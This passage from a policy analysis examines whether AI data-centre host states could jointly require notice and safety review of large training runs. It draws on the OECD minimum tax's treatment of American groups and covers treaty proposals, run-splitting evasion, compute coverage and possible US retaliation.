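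The terms also discourage hosts from quietly sparing American companies. A domestic top-up tax keeps its recognised status only if the host applies it consistently and without discrimination, whether or not a group has claimed the exemption. In September 2026 the OECD added guidance under which explicitly conditional taxes do not count. These are, broadly, taxes that a company owes only if the minimum tax rules apply to it.

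The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) describes the domestic taxes as a primary way to protect local tax bases, particularly in developing countries. Alvarez & Marsal expect them to become the main way of enforcing the minimum tax in most cases. The table applies the outcome to the earlier example of €100 million in profit.

| | French parent | American parent, since 2026 |
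|---|---|---|
| Host has a domestic top-up tax | Host collects €10 million | Host collects €10 million |
| Host has none | France collects €10 million | Nobody collects it under the OECD rules, though American tax on foreign profits may apply |

The host therefore kept its territorial power to tax but lost much of the reason to use it on American groups. If a low-tax host doesn't charge the minimum tax, no other country applying the OECD rules will collect the shortfall below the minimum rate from an American company. The company may still owe American tax, but the OECD judges the American system by the overall rate on companies' foreign profits, so low tax in one country can partly offset higher tax in another. An American group might then save money by moving profits to a host without the minimum tax.

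The governments foresaw this and agreed to review the arrangement by 2029, looking for, among other things, a material increase in profits in low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax. They promised to act on any substantial risk but did not agree in advance how.

The exemption also depends on changes to national law. Britain said it would apply the exemption from 1 January 2026, but Switzerland has traditionally been reluctant to legislate retroactively, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *What a relief*. Liechtenstein, which introduced the minimum tax in 2024, has also had to take account of the new treatment of American groups.

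### How far the tax is a guide to rules on training

One encouraging sign for host states is that the United States accepted a tax that each host collects on its own territory, even though it had enough power to win an exemption from rules that applied to its companies across borders. A notice requirement for training in Abu Dhabi or Narvik would have the same territorial basis. A rule that let Norway regulate an American developer's training in Texas would be more like the undertaxed profits rule, and the United States would probably resist it more strongly.

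But a territorial basis did not protect Canada's digital services tax, which applied to large companies' revenue from Canadian users and fell mostly on American firms. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June 2025, the day before the G7 statement, and on 29 June Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax. The domestic top-up tax may have survived because it applies to large groups from every country, or because companies can credit it against their American tax. We cannot tell from these two cases which reason mattered more. A host that set its training threshold so high that only one American tenant reached it would risk similar trade pressure from the United States.

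The minimum tax also had support that a group of host states might not have. Many of the countries that negotiated it were home to large multinationals, and the rules had force abroad because these countries were willing to tax their own companies. The Biden administration backed the 2021 agreement, although Congress never adopted it. None of the leading AI developers is based in the four host states compared here, so these states could not put the same pressure on a fifth host that stayed out. They would need help from the developers' home countries or from countries with large markets for AI.

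Tax compliance is also much easier to check than AI safety. Large groups already prepare audited accounts, and the minimum tax adds a standard return that governments can exchange. A host could check a developer's compute use in a similar way, since the data centre operator already records chips and hours for billing. But the host could not tell from those records whether the model was dangerous or whether the developer had tested it properly. To judge that, officials or outside evaluators would need access to work that developers keep secret from competitors and foreign governments.

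If a host fails to collect a tax, it or another country can often recover the money later, with interest. A large training run, however, could be over within two weeks, and no other government could then carry out the pre-run check that the host had missed. Another country could still test the finished model before allowing its sale, but that test would not cover a model the developer kept for its own research.

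## An agreement among host states: terms, coverage and ways it could fail

If a host state misses a check, no other government can make up for it, so host states that wanted to rely on one another's checks would have to agree on them in advance. Researchers have drafted several international agreements on AI, but most depend on trade restrictions or control of the chip supply and give authority over foreign-run data centres a minor role at most.

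### What the existing proposals rely on

One plan is an agreement among middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight. It aims to prevent superintelligence, or AI that surpasses humans at all mental tasks, without assuming that either superpower will help at first. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties for dangerous research would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, then to full economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of both world GDP and world population.

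The four host countries compared here have roughly 2% of world GDP and 1% of world population. They would need many partners, and the population condition would be hard to meet without India or a long list of other populous countries. A rule based on hosting needs no such minimum, because even a host with a small market can refuse a training run on its territory. But the hosts could not block a run in Texas, which the trade penalties are meant to deter.

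The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has proposed a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The coalition would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the computing power of about 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The first phase of Stargate UAE could reach the ban's limit in under three hours, so advance notice would be useless at that level and inspectors would have to be on site permanently. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

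Under this plan, the American government could give orders to American companies abroad, but it would still need host states to admit inspectors and to deal with operators such as the British company Nscale. Host authority would also help with developers from countries that stay out of the agreement. In a post on partial membership, MIRI explains that members would verify how their chips are used, partly to stop non-members from using them remotely. A host would use the same power against a foreign tenant.

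*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country's own regulator would apply the agreed standards to developers. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export chips to those countries. Certification could require a country to have such bans in its law, so a government that wanted to stop enforcing them would have to give up its own market access.

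Host authority would add most to this plan if a model counted as coming from the country where the developer trained it. A certified host could then attract developers who wanted to sell to other members. If a model's origin depended on where the developer had its headquarters, an American company would gain nothing by training in a certified host country.

A host can also license the operator of the machines, a power that most middle powers lack. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes middle powers as having to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. It also reports an argument that European AI rules will spread less than European privacy rules did, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. A training rule is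 harder to confine to one market, because the main training run happens only once and the developer would have to comply or train somewhere else.

### Minimum terms

An agreement among host states could be short. The six commitments in the table would let members rely on each other without a new international organisation.

| Term | What each member would promise |
|---|---|
| One threshold | To require notice before any training run that will take a model past 10²⁶ operations, counting operations in other countries |
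| Shared registers | To enter large sites, operators, large customers and declared runs in a database open to the other members' regulators |
| Equal treatment | To apply the same duties to its own developers, other members' developers and those from non-member states |
| Mutual recognition | To accept another member's recent inspection or safety review unless the facts have changed |
| No waiver | To grant no exemption by contract, treaty or data embassy |
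| Joint response | To keep the rule in force when another member faces retaliation, and to refuse any training run that has left that member to avoid it |

The threshold should be familiar to American developers because California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, according to Schwab and colleagues. A host agreement with the same figure would be harder to portray as a foreign attack on American companies. The duty would arise only when the developer asked to use machines in a member state, although counting operations in other countries might look like regulation of conduct abroad. The minimum tax similarly uses a group's worldwide turnover to decide whether it applies.

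Members would have to lower the threshold if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. A treaty amendment that every parliament had to approve would be too slow. MIRI's draft lets a technical body change the limits at once when waiting would be dangerous, unless the governing council objects. Host states might accept a similar procedure for a duty to give notice, but they would probably want a vote before extending it to safety reviews.

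Equal treatment would both bind and protect developers based in non-member states. An American company would have to follow the rule even if the United States had not joined the agreement, and a member state could not make the rule stricter for a Chinese company than for its own companies. Each government could still refuse a customer under export control or security law, but it would have to do so separately from the safety check.

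Mutual recognition is the term most likely to weaken the others, because a developer could take its safety plan to the least demanding regulator and then use the approval everywhere. Members could limit this by agreeing on the minimum contents of a review and letting any regulator reopen a review if it explained why to the other regulators. Small governments might also lack qualified staff. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could monitor companies for states that want help. They also warn that states might use monitoring to obtain developers' technology, so host regulators should probably share the result of a review but not the technical file.

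The ban on waivers would have applied to the Saudi draft law on data embassies if the draft let a foreign state's law override the notice requirement. The ban would not cancel stabilisation clauses that a host had already signed, so members should disclose them when they join.

The agreement would also need a rule on leaving. MIRI's draft gives a departing state 12 months, during which it must help to neutralise its large chip clusters. No host would agree to neutralise its clusters as part of a notice requirement. A 12-month notice period alone would still be useful. It is much longer than a typical run at a large site, so a host could not quickly leave to accept a run that another member had just refused.

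### Training split across countries

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and divides it equally among five sites, each in a different host country. Each country requires notice of runs above 10²⁶ operations but counts only the operations performed on its own territory. Every site performs exactly 10²⁶ operations, so the developer never has to notify any of the countries. Under the pooled rule, the developer would have to declare the full 5 × 10²⁶ before starting at the first site.

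A dishonest developer might declare five unrelated jobs instead. How soon the regulators could notice depends on whether the developer uses the sites in turn or at the same time. The table assumes that operators report daily and that each site performs 10²⁰ operations a second, about as many as the whole first phase of Stargate UAE could perform.

| | One site after another | All five together |
|---|---|---|
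| Length of the run | 58 days | 12 days |
| Highest total at any one site | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Combined total passes 10²⁶ | After 12 days, when the second site starts | After 2.3 days |
| Share of the run still to come | 80% | 80% |
| Data moving between sites | A copy of the model at each change of site | Frequent exchanges throughout the run |

The shared register would work only if officials could tell that the five jobs belonged to one model. The developer could rent each site through a different company, so operators would have to identify the owner behind each customer. Heavy traffic between the sites would be a useful warning if they worked together, but there would be much less to notice if they worked in turn and passed the model from one to the next. A model with a trillion parameters, together with the data needed to resume training, might take up 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second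 connection could carry in about 20 minutes.

Officials would also have to separate training from inference, because a register that recorded only each customer's total use would flag nearly every large tenant.

Pooling could still work if some of the sites were outside the agreement. If three of the five were in the United States, the two sites in member states would together perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. If four were in the United States, the one remaining host would know only about its own 10²⁶ and would have to trust the developer's declaration about the rest. If that declaration later proved false, all the members could refuse the developer's next run, but the developer would already have its model.

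### How much computing the members would cover

The earlier site figures allow a rough estimate of what such an agreement would cover. For running capacity, the table uses the 15.7 GW of IT power that Epoch AI counts at the 99 sites it tracks. For the end of 2028, it uses the 35.5 GW projected in the September 2026 dataset that Globaia republishes. For Saudi Arabia, the calculation adds the roughly 370 MW of Humain projects under construction or contract to both the members' total and the world total.

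| Members | Running now | End of 2028 without the UAE | End of 2028 with the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and Malaysia | 515 MW (3.3%) | 607 MW (1.7%) | 1,607 MW (4.5%) |
| The same and Australia | 556 MW (3.5%) | 648 MW (1.8%) | 1,648 MW (4.6%) |
| The same, Australia and Saudi Arabia | 556 MW (3.5%) | 1,018 MW (2.8%) | 2,018 MW (5.6%) |

Including the UAE doesn't change the first column because Stargate UAE is not yet running. Nearly all of the running capacity is at one Malaysian campus, Nusajaya. By the end of 2028, Stargate UAE would account for about half of the largest group's capacity. Without the UAE, every group's share would fall below today's level, mainly because American sites are growing faster.

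These shares are probably too high. Epoch AI lists smaller sites abroad than in the United States, and its dataset may not yet include many American projects that will open by 2028. *AI data centers*, also by Epoch AI, estimates that the sites it tracks had only 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. This implies a world total of about 32 million H100-equivalents, of which the running sites in Norway and Malaysia have about 2%. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out some computing in member states, such as the second DayOne campus in Johor.

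Even if every country except the United States and China joined, more than four-fifths of the AI compute that Epoch AI has counted since 2022 would remain outside the agreement.

The members could matter more to particular developers. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's published power capacity that the company uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Stargate UAE is due to have 2.0 million by early 2028, though OpenAI's other capacity will also have grown by then. Malaysia is similarly important to Chinese developers, at least while American rules let them rent chips there. Singapore would be a valuable member for the same reason.

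### Does a host's position improve after construction?

In 1971 the American economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" in oil and mining. A company choosing where to dig can make governments compete to offer low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has paid for a mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes or take a share of the business. The company will usually stay as long as it earns more than it would by leaving.

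By the same logic, Brookings warns that hosts could gain leverage over American decisions, since a large data centre is expensive to move. Epoch AI estimates that a large site typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

The time needed to replace a site may be an even better argument for the hosts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a developer that had to wait a year to replace 1,000 MW would lose more than $5 billion. At that rate, delaying the whole site by five days would cost about $70 million. A safety review would cost less because the machines could do other work in the meantime. A developer already using a site should therefore accept a short review even if it dislikes the rule.

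Oil is an imperfect comparison, though. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare companies that sell "sovereign" AI to governments with the foreign oil companies of the twentieth century. They point out that an oil company must go where the oil is, whereas the industry presents AI as something any country can grow. Oil producers also coordinated their production policies in 1973, but the data centre hosts have no comparable share of the world's supply.

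Vernon's argument also assumes that the foreign company has paid for the parts of the project that can't be moved. At Stargate UAE, most of the sunk cost probably falls on G42, an Emirati company, which weakens the host's position. The argument fits Narvik better because Nscale is foreign and has invested in the site, but there too the American tenant could look for space elsewhere.

A data centre needs new chips every few years to stay useful for frontier training, whereas a mine can produce for decades with the same shafts. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a cluster with a tenth of the computing power sold in a quarter today would equal less than 1% of a quarter's sales in three years. The American government controls the replacements through its export rules, so the host would have to bargain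 again for each new generation of chips.

The hosts' best reply is that the power connection lasts much longer than the chips. The company that installs the next generation of chips needs electricity, cooling and a building, and the host controls access to all three. If Washington stopped chip deliveries to punish the host, it would also hurt the American tenant. This reply is strongest where developers cannot get enough power at home. Brookings reports that some American states are considering moratoriums on new data centres and some counties already have them. But developers in the United States are also building their own power plants beside data centres to avoid waiting for the grid, and the Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the UAE as the two most competitive places to build.

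Developers could also get around the agreement by using existing American capacity. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a company could try to outbid other users for chips. It might not find several hundred thousand chips at one site, and cloud companies may have promised the capacity to others. But if it could buy out existing customers, it could replace one delayed run without waiting for a new data centre.

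Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence, run it on data centres in the United States and remain under American jurisdiction. The current distribution of compute supports this expectation. If he is right, host states will have very little leverage, because the most important training runs will never come under a host agreement.

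Hosts can answer that Davidson's claim is a forecast, and that companies could make it less accurate by following his own advice. He recommends that middle powers build secure data centres with frontier developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. He thinks developers would benefit too, because sites abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with the American government. The more of these deals developers made, the more frontier computing would fall under foreign territorial authority.

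Davidson could reply that inference abroad is enough for such a deal, so the decisive training could stay in America. A host also has limited bargaining power. If it uses its land and electricity to obtain guaranteed access to models, the developer may refuse to accept a safety condition as well. In late 2026, the UAE or Norway would probably prefer access to the best models over a safety condition. Davidson's position fits present conditions better than the Brookings warning, which describes what could happen if large clusters abroad became a normal part of frontier development.

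### Retaliation against a group of hosts

American retaliation would probably start with what the hosts need most. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) considers how Washington might react if middle powers pooled their AI capacity, a less direct challenge than a joint rule on training. Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms on which cloud companies may serve customers, use security relationships to discourage governments from taking part, or restrict semiconductor imports under Section 232, an American law on trade and national security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the American government's AI plan already names tariffs and controls on foreign-made goods as ways to bring allies into line on exports.

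Washington has also shown that it can cut off the models themselves. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A host that joined the agreement partly to secure access to frontier AI could lose that access in the dispute.

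Members may not all face the same pressure. The United States could offer the UAE a permanent export status for G42, threaten Malaysia with tariffs and leave Norway alone. Each government would then have a different reason to give way, and the first to do so might gain the tenants that the others had lost. This is the main reason for a joint response clause. The clause would only need to commit members to keeping the rule in place and refusing training runs displaced from other members. It would not have to require counter-sanctions, which small states would probably not carry out anyway.

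Trager and colleagues' idea of making enforcement a condition of certification could discourage members from accepting runs that another member had suspended. If a member did so, all the other members would stop recognising its inspections and safety reviews. Developers that used several hosts would have some reason to avoid that member. The penalty would mean little to a developer that wanted only one large site.

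Brookings suggests that middle powers prepare for pressure by buying from several suppliers, stockpiling chips and making workloads easy to move. This advice suits a government that wants to keep its hospitals and power grid running, but it suits a host agreement less well, because stored chips lose value quickly and portable workloads are easier to move out of the host state. Europe, Japan and South Korea are in a stronger position, since American chip production depends on their machines, materials and memory. Brookings advises them not to use that dependence as a weapon, but their joining the agreement would be enough to make retaliation more harmful to the United States.

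American opposition could also stop an agreement before anyone signed it. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the letter describes Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, as a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not name China, and American officials could apply the same words to a pact among host states. Reuters could not find out whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is better evidence of thinking in Washington than of policy.

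### Willingness in late 2026

None of the four host governments appears to have proposed a joint rule on training. Emirati and Malaysian officials have publicly sided with American technology or chip rules, and Saudi Arabia would give up some authority over data centres under its draft law. Norway could most easily join a joint rule because it could add a condition to its planned licences, but it would bring little frontier computing on its own.

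Middle powers more widely have a similar record. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Governments that dealt with models directly mostly built the capacity to observe them, and almost none of their evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found. A shared register would fit this pattern quite well, but a power to stop a run would be new for nearly all of these jurisdictions.

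Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI regulation, thinks these states should concentrate on how people use AI models, according to a summary of his argument by Schwab and colleagues. He argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. A host rule avoids part of this objection because it does not regulate development inside the United States. The American government could still oppose the rule, as it opposed Canada's digital services tax.

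A serious accident might change governments' minds. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that real global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only if governments can build on existing institutions. Host states could prepare by starting with the register. Two countries could link their registers without much cost, and later members could add inspections and safety reviews.

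An agreement could also build on promises made by the developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments are voluntary, so either company could narrow or drop them. A host state could make them binding for training on its territory by forbidding the operator to supply compute above the threshold unless an independent evaluator had access to the developer's work. The evaluator would have to tell the regulator if the developer withdrew that access during the training run.

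A company that already planned to admit evaluators would lose little, and its competitors would face the same condition if they used the same hosts. Small governments would not need their own experts to examine a model. The members would have to agree on which evaluators counted as independent, and the developer should not be able to dismiss an evaluator for reporting a problem. American security rules could limit the choice of evaluators. After the order of June 2026, a developer might have to refuse a Norwegian or Malaysian evaluator access to an unreleased model, so the members might need to accept American evaluators and require them to report to the host as well.
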